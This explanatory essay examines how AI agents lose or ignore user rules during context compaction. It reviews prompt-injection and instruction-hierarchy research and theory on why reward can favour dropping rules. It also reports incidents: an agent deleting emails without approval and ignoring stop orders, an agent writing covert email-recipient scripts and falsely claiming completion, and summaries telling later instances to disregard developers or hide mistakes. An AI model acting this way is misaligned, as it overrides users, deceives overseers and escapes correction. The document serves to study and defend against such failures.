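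A harness can avoid predicting which valid rules will matter. *Ghost in the Context* proposes that, before each call to the model, the harness should include every active rule that could apply to any action available to the agent. It should check that these rules fit into a reserved part of the context, and stop if they do not. Explicit rules are short, so they will usually fit. It is harder to decide which rules to include, because the harness must recognize each rule, determine whether its source had the authority to set it, and know whether it has expired.

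### Separating instructions from data

Reliably separating the text that is allowed to direct an agent from the text it should only read would solve much of the authority problem. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi et al., 2024) points out that modern processors can enforce a similar separation by marking regions of memory as non-executable, which prevents data from being run as code. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.

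OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to make this distinction in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked text by source, from the developer's system message at the top to the user's messages, the model's own outputs and tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore or refuse it. For example, if the system message sets up a bot that sells cars, the model should follow a user's request to speak Spanish but not a request to become a gardening assistant.

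The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, the team split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen them. The paper reports that defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became somewhat more likely to ignore or refuse harmless requests.

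OpenAI now ranks instructions by source, in the order system, developer, user and tool. A compactor could use this ranking to decide which text can set rules. But the ranking is mainly for resolving conflicts between instructions, and a compactor must also handle instructions that conflict with nothing. In training, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction that appeared during browsing or tool use as misaligned. They could not extend this to all lower-ranked text, because a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be much less useful. Under their rule for tools, the model would ignore both the README's warning and the planted command.

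Compaction can also destroy the information that the ranking depends on. A model writes the summary, mixing material from users, files and web pages. If the harness inserts the summary as a user message, a sentence from a web page gains the user's authority, whereas inserting it as a model output lowers the rank of the user's own rule. The hierarchy can survive compaction only if the summary records who supplied each rule and with what authority, or if the harness stores the rules separately.

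Zverev and colleagues developed a way to measure separation. They put a small extra task, called a probe, into either the instructions or the data. In one example, the model has to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has carried out the probe. The separation score takes the probes that a model carries out when they are in the instructions, and gives the share that it leaves alone when they are in the data:

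separation = (carried out in the instructions and not in the data) ÷ (carried out in the instructions)

On 9,160 examples, GPT-4 scored 20.8% when only the system and user roles separated instructions from data. It scored 95.3% with the best prompt the researchers found, which marked the data and told the model not to follow instructions in it. GPT-4 had helped to create the examples, which may have given it an advantage. Fine-tuning (further training) raised the average score of seven smaller models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But these models then carried out only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to, down from 67.8%, so some had become worse at following instructions in general. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

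The paper also describes a mistake that involves no attacker. A model acting as an email client had instructions to summarise some emails without obeying any requests in them. One email asked its recipient to send a confirmation, and the model sent it. A compactor reading the same email could make a similar mistake by listing the confirmation among the user's pending tasks.

### Typed channels

Another way to separate instructions from data is to label them outside the text itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how a model represents its input. A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and in an ordinary model the word "delete" has the same embedding in a user's rule as in a log. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed 90 degrees, so the two uses of the word differ from the first layer onwards. In models with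 7 to 13 billion parameters, this raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, compared with the same models trained with markers around the data and a prompt explaining them. The models remained about as useful on most measures.

*LLMON* (2026) describes a markup language that labels instructions and data and specifies which instruction to execute. On a test with distracting instructions, models with ordinary training scored close to zero, while models trained on the markup scored above 83%. A later paper, *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), describes training data in which up to three instructions compete. These results suggest that models can learn to follow explicit labels.

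ASIDE still needs the tokens to be labeled. It assumes that the system can identify in advance which tokens are data, as an email client can with the body of an email, and leaves inferring a token's role at run time out of scope. A harness can often label a tool result because it put the result into the context itself. It has no similar way to identify which sentence in a user's long message is a lasting rule, so typed channels help with the source test but leave the permission and scope tests to the model.

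### How well current models separate them

Newer models still make frequent errors when instructions conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios. When a user's request conflicted with a rule in the system message, the models followed the system message 84.6% of the time on average. When the conflicting instruction was in a tool's output, they kept to the user's requirements only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, depending on the model.

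Several models resisted unauthorised tool actions better than they resisted instructions that changed the language or facts of a response. This could be a problem for compaction, because a compactor's only output is a written response. But McCauley and colleagues did not test compacting a session's history, and each of their tasks contained only one user turn.

The form of the labels matters too. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on conflicts between instructions with many levels of privilege. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 performed more than 8% worse when only the format of the prompt changed. If a harness labels a rule "from the user", the wording of that label may therefore affect how well it works.

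In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (October 2026), Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah tested whether 20 models could tell a user's own words from text pasted into the same message. Each message contained a request to edit the pasted text, then the text itself, then a casual comment from the user. They counted how often the comment ended up in the edited text. In one case, a user's remark about barely sleeping reappeared in a technical question as "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified". When only a line break separated the comment from the pasted text, the error rate ranged from 7.7% to 66.7%.

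| Condition | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break only | 19.0% | 32.0% | 29.3% |
| Extra blank line | 21.0% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Markers around the pasted text | 2.0% | 11.7% | 3.0% |
| Markers and an instruction to leave out text outside them | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Line break only, with a comment that resembles the pasted text | 56.0% | 65.3% | 64.3% |

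Users of coding agents often write messages like these. Someone might paste a long error log and type "leave the legacy folder alone" underneath. A compactor could mistake that sentence for part of the log and discard it, even if the harness protected the user's own words. This is an extrapolation, since Panthi and colleagues tested editing, and the comments in their tests contained no requests. A direct command might stand out more. But a rule about folders also resembles the text around it, and 19 of the 20 models made more errors when the comments fitted the pasted text.

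Software can record the boundary before it disappears. Panthi and colleagues report that in September 2026 the chat box of Claude Code in the VS Code editor began marking pasted text that has more than 800 characters or two line breaks. A length threshold like this would leave 100 of their 300 examples unmarked. In the table, the models did far better with a marked boundary than when they had to infer one, which supports recording the source when the text arrives.

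### Is perfect separation possible?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model can guarantee perfect separation if it processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way. Their argument begins with the problem of recovering provenance from a model's internal representations. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

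*P* = ½ × (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A distance of 0.99 would leave an error rate of 0.5%. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap at all, and words such as "you" and "should" appear in both kinds of text with the same embedding.

The paper then notes that a model's attention mechanism feeds untrusted text into the computation that decides whether to refuse a request or call a tool. An attacker can write the same content in endless ways, and finite training can't cover them all. The authors conclude that a guarantee has to come from outside the shared computation.

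The argument about embeddings is weaker for a model's later layers, where a word's representation also reflects its surroundings. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap in those layers. ASIDE also removes one of the premises, because it gives a token a different embedding in each role. Even if the theorem holds, it rules out only a guarantee against every possible input, so a low error rate on ordinary inputs is still possible. For a compactor that summarises a clean-up with no attacker involved, an error rate of 0.5% would be a large improvement.

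Where an attacker may be involved, the theorem is a reason to put the final decision outside the model. The theorem does not apply to an external policy engine, a program that decides whether a tool call may go ahead. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and role labels as useful practices that don't create a hard security boundary, and lists policy engines and typed regions of context among the possible remedies.

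### The frame problem

A deeper objection is that labeling every rule correctly would not be enough, because what a rule forbids depends on facts, and there is no fixed list of the facts that could matter. In the running example, suppose one line in the build log shows that the build loads a parser from a folder called old, which makes the folder part of the codebase. If the compactor keeps the rule word for word but drops that line, the agent can delete the folder with nothing in its context to show that this breaks the rule. The line was tool output with no command in it, and nobody could have recognized its importance without considering whether the agent might delete that folder.

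This resembles the frame problem in philosophy and artificial intelligence. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes presented it as a difficulty in logic, where describing what an action changes also seemed to require stating everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the broader puzzle of how a reasoner works out which facts are relevant to a decision without checking all of them.

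Daniel Dennett illustrated the puzzle with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers then build a second robot that considers the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working out that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A compactor is in a similar position, because it would have to compare every line of a log with every act the agent might later perform, before anyone knows what those acts will be.

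The objection shows that no compactor can be certain of keeping everything that bears on a rule, but not that explicit rules are hard to keep. A harness can preserve "do not delete the codebase" without working out what counts as the codebase, and an agent that still has the rule has a reason to find out. The question also becomes easier once the agent proposes a particular act, such as deleting the old folder, because it can reread the build log to check whether anything uses that folder. If the deletion is irreversible, it can also ask the user.

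Rereading the log doesn't help with facts that appeared only in conversation. If the user mentioned only there that the archive folder was the only copy, no file will contain that fact. This is a reason to keep everything the user typed, including statements that don't look like rules, while there is room. Even then, the agent will search for a missing fact only if something in its context suggests that the deletion might be a problem.

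## What theory predicts when an agent edits its own instructions

An agent that edits its own context decides which rules its later steps will see. If it aims only at a high task score, it can't lower its score by forgetting a rule and sometimes raises it. If it aims at what the user wants, it has good reason to keep the rule. Both results have short proofs, but these assume an ideal agent that always picks the best available action. They show what an agent has an incentive to do, and a language model may or may not act on that incentive.

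### When the score covers only the task

Let *A* be the set of acts available to the agent, *F* the acts that the rule forbids, and *S*(*a*) the task score of an act *a*. While the rule is in the context and the agent obeys it, the agent chooses from *A* without *F*, written *A* \ *F*. Once the rule is gone, it chooses from all of *A*. Every act in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so

max *S*(*a*) over *A* ≥ max *S*(*a*) over *A* \ *F*

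Dropping the rule therefore never lowers the best score the agent can reach, and raises it whenever some forbidden act scores higher than every permitted one. Suppose a grader gives the repository clean-up one point per gigabyte freed.

| Act | Task score | Does the codebase rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear caches and build output | 60 | No |
| Clear those and remove old branches | 70 | No |
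| Clear those and delete an old-looking source directory | 95 | Yes |

An agent that keeps the rule scores 70 at best, and one that drops it scores 95. If the source directory took up no space, both would score 70, so an agent would gain nothing by dropping the rule.

The derivation assumes that the agent picks the best act, but a fallible agent can do worse with more options. For example, if the grader also ran the build, an agent that deleted the source directory might fail the task, and the rule would have prevented that mistake. The derivation also assumes that the agent obeys the rule while it can see it. An agent that would ignore the rule scores 95 either way, so deleting the rule only saves 12 tokens. A model that reliably follows written rules therefore has the strongest incentive to delete one, because only such a model loses points by having it.

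*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) builds tasks around the same inequality. Each task can be completed within the rules, but some violation earns more reward than any compliant strategy. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior led to reward. In one kind of task, the agent completed jobs using local computation and an outside service, and its instructions limited how many requests it could send to the service. The agent could get more genuine work done by exceeding the limit. The untrained model broke the limit in 27.1% of attempts. After training on task reward alone, it did so in 75.0%, and its verified work rose from 0.675 to 0.908, where 1 means all the work was done.

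Even when tasks with such a conflict made up only a quarter of the training mix, the model broke the limit and earned reward for it in 97.9% of attempts after 128 training updates. The limit stayed in the instructions throughout, so the model learned to break a rule it could still read. A model that has learned this has little to gain from deleting the rule.

### A grader that still holds the rule

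Now suppose that the grader subtracts a penalty *λ* whenever the agent breaks the rule. Deleting the source directory then scores 95 − *λ*, which is worse than 70 once *λ* exceeds 25. In general, the choice reverses when

*λ* > max *S*(*a*) over *F* − max *S*(*a*) over *A* \ *F*

Shen derives the same threshold. If the grader catches only a share *d* of violations, the penalty has to exceed 25/*d*. For example, if it catches one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than 100 points.

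If breaking the rule always brings a penalty of 40, an agent that keeps the rule in its instructions still scores 70. An agent that has dropped the rule takes an act that looks worth 95 and ends up with 55. Forgetting the rule now lowers its score by 15 points, because it can't avoid the penalty for a rule it no longer knows about, so the penalty gives the agent a selfish reason to preserve the text.

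This works only if the grader has its own copy of the rule. A grader that reads just the compacted context finds no rule about the codebase and subtracts nothing, so the reward for forgetting is 95 again. A human reviewer who checks the agent's actions against its summary has the same problem.

In Shen's experiment, a penalty for any violation in the execution history cut violations to 8.3%, and none of the remaining ones provably earned more than the best compliant strategy. Verified work was 0.689, slightly more than before training but well below what the model achieved by exceeding its limit. The trained model also adjusted to different limits. In one pair of runs, it sent 9 requests under a tight limit and 17 under a looser one, without breaking either. The job and its scoring were the same in both runs, so the model must have learned the limit from its written instructions. It would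 probably do worse without those instructions, and the penalty is meant to create this incentive to keep them.

### When the agent aims at what the user wants

For an agent trying to do what the user wants, a rule is evidence of what the user wants. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that evidence that takes no resources to obtain never lowers the expected utility of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

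Suppose the agent is deciding whether to delete an old folder. Deletion saves the user $10 if they don't mind losing the folder and costs them $100 if they do. Without an instruction, the agent estimates a 5% chance that they would mind.

| Plan | User doesn't mind (95%) | User minds (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the folder | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Delete without checking | 0.95 × $10 = $9.50 | 0.05 × −$100 = −$5 | $4.50 |
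| Read the user's instruction, then choose | $9.50 | $0 | $9.50 |

Reading the instruction is worth $5, the difference between the last two rows. Good's proof generalises this. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the value of act *j* when the evidence turns out to be *k*, multiplied by the probability of *k*. Then

Σ*ₖ* max*ⱼ* *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ max*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *f*(*j*, *k*)

The left side uses the best act for each piece of evidence, while the right side uses a single act for all of them. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best for every piece of evidence.

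The theorem is about gathering new evidence, whereas a pruning agent already has the evidence and is deciding whether to keep it. As Torsell explains, Good dealt with this by treating a person's existing evidence as a record, so that consulting the record counts as an observation. The agent's context is such a record for its later steps. The $5 is what the instruction is worth to an agent that has not yet read it. An agent that has read "do not delete this folder", and believes it, expects to lose the full $100 if a later step runs without the instruction.

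*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence. This is relevant to summaries, where an agent may be unsure whether a line reports the user's words or its own guess. Such a line still has value if the agent gives it the right weight.

An agent with this aim would therefore drop a valid rule only by mistake or to save tokens, and saving tokens is rarely a good reason unless the rule is as long as a policy document.

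Good's theorem has other conditions that agents may not meet. One, which *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out, is that learning the evidence must not change what the acts are worth. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may prefer not to learn who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. Likewise, an agent that has to mark essays anonymously is better off forgetting the students' names. But few prohibitions lose their value because the agent knows them.

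A more serious condition for language models is that the later decision-maker must use the evidence rationally. If a model reads "do not delete the codebase" as a ban on deleting anything, keeping the rule could make the clean-up worse, and rewording it might help. The proof also assumes precise probabilities and values. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, and a language model's probably aren't precise.

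### Keeping a rule without obeying it

An agent that treats a rule as evidence may still overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that serves a human but is unsure what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off. If the human always chooses well, the robot's incentive to wait is

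Δ = min{expected gain from good acts, expected loss from bad acts}

where each expectation includes the probability of that case. In the folder example this is min{$9.50, $5}, or $5. It equals the value of reading the instruction, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves compare their reasoning to the theorem on the value of information.

The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the agent puts the chance that the user minds at one in 10,000, checking is worth only 1 cent, which is less than the 2.4 cents it costs to keep a 12-token rule for 1,000 requests at the price used earlier. An overconfident agent could therefore discard the rule to save money. The incentive can also disappear if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't be able to switch the car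 off. An agent that treats its user as careless might apply the same reasoning to the user's rules, with much less justification.

Better information doesn't always make an agent more deferential. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that giving the human or the assistant more information can't lower their expected payoff, but it also shows that a better-informed human can give the assistant a reason to wait for approval less often. Keeping the full record may therefore improve decisions without guaranteeing that the agent asks before it acts.

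### Agents that can modify themselves

The results so far cover what an agent gains by keeping or dropping a rule, but not whether the agent will foresee the effect on its later behaviour. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined when this holds. In their model, each action can also replace the agent's policy, which determines what it does in any situation, or its utility function, which scores outcomes.

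The paper compares three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best move is to install a function that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1, because it then gets the highest possible total whatever happens in the world. If each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, where *γ* is between 0 and 1, that total is 1/(1 − *γ*), or 10 when *γ* is 0.9. In the paper's example, a chess agent finds a bug that lets it change its own utility function, so it no longer needs to win at chess.

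An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will not change. Because it expects self-modification to make no difference, the agent is indifferent to it and may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but predicts what its modified self would do. It values an action as

*Q* = E[*u* + *γV*]

where E is the expected value, *u* is the utility of the next step and *V* is the value of what the modified policy would do afterwards, both measured by the present utility function. If the chess agent were realistic, it would foresee that a self satisfied with any result would play badly, so it would leave the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only modifications that leave its later choices equally good by its original standard.

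Goal preservation has drawbacks too. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, the agent may modify itself to stop learning.

### Applying this to a rule in the context

These theorems are about an agent's policy and utility function, but a rule such as "do not delete the codebase" is part of its input. Removing the rule from context is closest to a change of policy, because the agent will then behave as if the user had never given the rule, which amounts to adopting a policy that ignores that part of the history. What the realistic agent does next depends on what its utility function covers.

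| Agent | What it does with a rule in its context |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic, aiming to satisfy whatever rules its context contains at the time | Deletes them, so that there is nothing left to violate |
| Ignorant | Prunes without considering how its later behaviour will change |
| Realistic, with the user's rules included in its goal | Keeps any rule that its later self will need |
| Realistic, with only the task in its goal | Deletes a rule if its later self would otherwise obey it and score less |

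The last row is an uncomfortable consequence of the result. An agent's foresight protects only its goal, and it helps the agent recognise a rule outside that goal as an obstacle. A less capable agent might lose the rule only by accident. However, this row goes beyond the theorem, which assumes an optimal agent. If an optimal agent's goal covered only the task, it would never obey the rule and so would have no need to delete it. The incentive to delete the rule arises in a mixed system, such as a language model that is trained to follow instructions in its context and then rewarded in further training for finishing tasks.

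The first row depends on how the designer words the goal. "Break none of the rules in your context" gives the agent a reason to empty the context. Changing the wording to "break none of the rules the user has given you" removes that reason, because deleting a message doesn't change what the user said. A grader that checks compliance against the compacted context has the same flaw as the first wording.

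Other parts of the model fit less well. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's utility and its beliefs about the environment do not depend on the modifications themselves. This assumption is roughly true for a repository, which responds to the agent's commands, not its memory. It fails if the agent reads its goal from the context, since editing the context then changes the goal. The model also gives every later policy the complete history, whereas an agent that has pruned its context can't see what it removed and may have no way to notice that removing it was a mistake.

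The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's chosen actions can lead to. A realistic agent could drop the codebase rule harmlessly if its plan never involved the source code. But a language model's output is usually somewhat random, so the model can depart from the plan after the rule is gone. The theorem also does not, according to the paper, stop an agent from tampering with its inputs, for example by making the chessboard program report wins that never happened. An agent that deletes the record of a failed test from its context is closer to tampering with its inputs than to changing its policy.

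### What trained pruning rewards

When an agent learns to prune its context by reinforcement learning, the practical issue is whether its reward depends on following the user's rules. *Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 when the agent succeeds at its task, −0.1 when it violates a constraint, and 0 otherwise. The constraints are operating limits, such as 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps. The tasks are questions to research and answer, so the agent would rarely gain anything by breaking a user's rule.

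The training method would still reinforce deleting a rule if the deletion helped the agent succeed. It runs five attempts at each task and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the agent had read the codebase rule in a file, and only the two attempts in which it deleted that text succeeded. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each step in the successful attempts, including the deletion, gets a training signal of (1 − 0.4)/0.49, or about +1.22, and each step in the failures gets about −0.82. The calculation does not distinguish between deleting clutter and deleting a restriction. Zhang and colleagues define the agent's working memory as its past actions and their results, so the agent seems unable to delete a rule in the user's opening message.

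*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent to write its own summaries. After compaction, the context contains the system message, the summary and normally the last two turns, so the user's original instruction survives only in the summary. The team prompts the agent for the goal, completed actions, observations, errors, current state and next steps, but not for anything the user has forbidden. Every summary shares the final reward for a correct solution. The team chose not to reward summary quality separately, because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details help the agent continue.

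There is strong reason to expect training to shape these summaries, because they affect how often the agent succeeds. On a set of software repairs, changing only the model that wrote the summaries raised the success rate from 49.0% to 55.5%, with the same model doing the repairs. But omitting the user's prohibition from a summary doesn't reduce the reward if the solution is still correct, and it increases the reward if the prohibition was an obstacle to solving the task. Li and colleagues report that the method is part of the training of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, so this kind of reward is already in use beyond small experiments. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also says its Composer model is trained to self-summarise.

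Task-only rewards teach a model to delete rules only if the training tasks contain rules that lower the reward when obeyed, the model tends to obey them, and it sometimes drops one by chance, which training can then reinforce. If ordinary coding tasks contain few such rules, training will mostly favor neither keeping nor deleting them. Under pressure to save space, the model could still drop a rule that never affected the reward.

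Some methods use other rewards. *RECAP* (2026) adds a reward for summaries that change the agent's behaviour little after compaction. This should protect a rule that affects the steps being compared, but not a rule against deletion if the agent is only reading logs in those steps. *SUMONE* (2026) rewards summaries that help a second model reconstruct hidden parts of the history, with a penalty for length. It does not reward the summariser for removing obstacles to the task, but a 12-token rule in 100,000 tokens of history contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction score. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes another system, Mem-α, which is rewarded for answering later questions accurately, so a rule affects the reward only if a question depends on it.

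A designer can also take the choice away from the agent. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent prunes its context but human instructions stay word for word. The agent has no action that deletes a user's rule, however much it might gain by deleting it. Teaching an agent to make the choice well is harder, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists learning what to forget under safety and compliance constraints as an open research problem.

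### Whether anyone has observed the incentive

There are theoretical arguments that a model can have an incentive to drop a rule, but no published experiment appears to show a model dropping one for that reason. Shen's experiments come closest. In them, task reward made violations more frequent and a penalty made them rarer, but the model never edited its instructions.

Experiments in which rules do disappear have other explanations, such as the focus on task continuity that Chen describes. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), violations rose only when the compacted context omitted the constraints, but the experimenters chose what to omit. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, partly because they relied on shortcuts associated with past success. This suggests that selecting memories for success can weaken caution, though none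 of these agents deleted a rule to get a better score.

A single faulty summary can't show whether an agent dropped a rule through carelessness or because the rule lowered its score, since both can produce the same text. To distinguish them, an experimenter could give a trained pruning agent two rules of equal length in the same position, only one of which lowers the task score. Carelessness should remove both about equally often. If the agent dropped the score-lowering rule more often, and the difference disappeared when a grader with its own copy of the rules penalised violations, that would be direct evidence of the incentive.

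## Reported incidents of lost or ignored rules

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue blamed compaction, which is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. Her explanation also doesn't account for why the agent continued after she told it to stop. In other reported cases, agents failed to follow instructions that were still available to them, and in one case compaction seems to have made an agent more careful.

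### The OpenClaw inbox

Yue had used the agent for weeks on what she called her toy inbox before she gave it access to her real one. According to her posts, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she told the agent to "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added a side constraint, "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

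Yue's screenshot of the chat, which Willison describes, shows the agent running commands to trash mail in bulk. In a comment in one command, the agent proposes trashing everything older than 15 February that isn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asks what it is doing, at 6:01 she tells it not to do that, at 6:02 she tells it to stop, and at 6:03 she writes "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continues. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. Dataconomy reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

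The screenshot is good evidence that the agent deleted mail without approval and continued after Yue objected. It doesn't show the summary that the compactor wrote. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* states as fact that the summary omitted her instruction, but it doesn't quote the summary and seems to rely on Yue's explanation. Wang and colleagues' laboratory reconstruction makes that explanation more likely, because the summary had dropped the rule in most of the sessions where their agent deleted email. But the summary could also have weakened Yue's rule, or the agent could have ignored a rule that the summary kept intact.

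The agent's own account doesn't show whether it had lost the rule. When Yue asked whether it remembered her telling it not to act until she approved, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That reply is still consistent with her explanation that the rule was lost, because her question restated the rule and gave the agent all it needed to answer. The agent could also have looked up the original message, since OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk.

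According to The Daily Star, the agent then said it had saved a new "hard rule" to its memory, requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. However, a model can also disregard its saved notes.

### Why the small inbox gave no warning

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Tests on a small inbox could show whether the agent obeyed a rule in its context, but not whether the rule would survive compaction. Suppose each email takes 500 tokens and the harness compacts at 150,000 tokens. Fifty test emails use 25,000 tokens, so the harness never compacts, however many times the user repeats the test in a fresh session. In an inbox of 1,000 emails, the harness compacts by about the 300th.

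A better trial would force compaction. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, recommends resetting a test agent's context partway through a long task, just before its next tool call. The tester runs this once with the original approval in place and once after withdrawing a required permission, and checks that the second run stops. For an email agent, the tester could use copies of real messages and block the commands that delete them.

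### The ignored stop messages

Losing the original instruction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after 6:01. Yue's orders to stop were new messages, and OpenClaw normally keeps recent messages intact when it compacts. If those orders had reached the agent, it would have had a reason to stop even if it had never seen the approval rule.

The harness may have held Yue's messages until the agent finished its current run, so that the model did not receive them in time, or the model may have received them and carried on. We can't tell which from the screenshot, because it shows what Yue typed in the chat, not the context the harness sent to the model. If the messages were waiting in a queue, the harness needs a way to interrupt the agent immediately. If the model read them, restoring the lost rule might not have helped, since the model was already disregarding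 a more direct instruction. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the model reading or obeying anything.

Before the incident, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had warned that the tool was unfinished and that people should treat it as early-stage technology. According to the Daily Star, users have also reported losing days of context to compactions they did not notice. These reports suggest that context loss was a wider problem, though losing track of a project is less dangerous than losing a restriction on what the agent may delete.

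### An agent that changed tasks after compaction

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, introduced a series of reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour by the company's own models. A later report describes an incident on 17 October 2026, during the training of an internal research model. The agent was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. After its harness compacted the context partway through, the agent "pursued an unrelated malicious email task", according to OpenAI's index as quoted by Zava. It wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing email but did not run them or send any email.

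The summary in this case was accurate. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* that it still described the fitness document, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a colleague had rebuilt the environment and began writing the email scripts. In its reasoning, the agent called the added recipient an "attacker".

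The agent retrieved the original task and recognised that it had nothing to do with email, but dismissed the mismatch as a quirk of the test environment. It told the user that the email feature was ready and never delivered the document. *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) also treats the agent's decision to continue after seeing its real task as the important part of the case.

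A retention check would have passed this summary, because it described the task correctly. Pinning the user's request probably wouldn't have been enough either, since the agent read the request again and continued. A check on the agent's actions had a better chance of preventing harm. An agent writing a fitness document doesn't need to send email, so the harness could have denied it that permission whatever the summary contained.

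The timing suggests that compaction contributed, but OpenAI suspects a link to training data intended to make models resist prompt injection (text planted in a file or web page to redirect an agent). According to Cornelißen, the company removed one such dataset but wrote that it could not be the only cause, because similar behaviour had appeared in models trained without it. OpenAI found eight similar cases in the same training run. It also pointed to Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 5.5 spontaneously generating prompt injections, but did not consider a shared cause established.

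### Summaries that add instructions

Two other entries in OpenAI's series concern summaries containing instructions the user never gave. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model from the Astra family had inserted instructions unrelated to its task. One summary included an instruction for the next instance of the model to disregard the developer's messages. The incident occurred on 18 July 2026, and OpenAI discovered it on 9 August. The company called the behaviour extremely rare and saw no obvious reward advantage that would explain it.

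The other entry concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which in some summaries instructed its continuation to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. One agent that had failed to find some historical data proposed making up plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Another noticed that the versions of some sources did not match their labels, and told its continuation not to mention this.

In these cases the compactor added an instruction instead of losing one. A compactor can therefore preserve every rule the user gave and still produce a dangerous summary. As in Navid's tutorial, the summary may not show that the instruction came from the model and not the user. Labelling each instruction with its source would help, but the harness would have to supply the label, because a compactor that invents an instruction could also invent its source.

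OpenAI detected instructions to conceal problems in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's. If the chance were the same at every compaction and independent of the others, a session with ten compactions would contain at least one such summary with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0215)¹⁰ ≈ 20%

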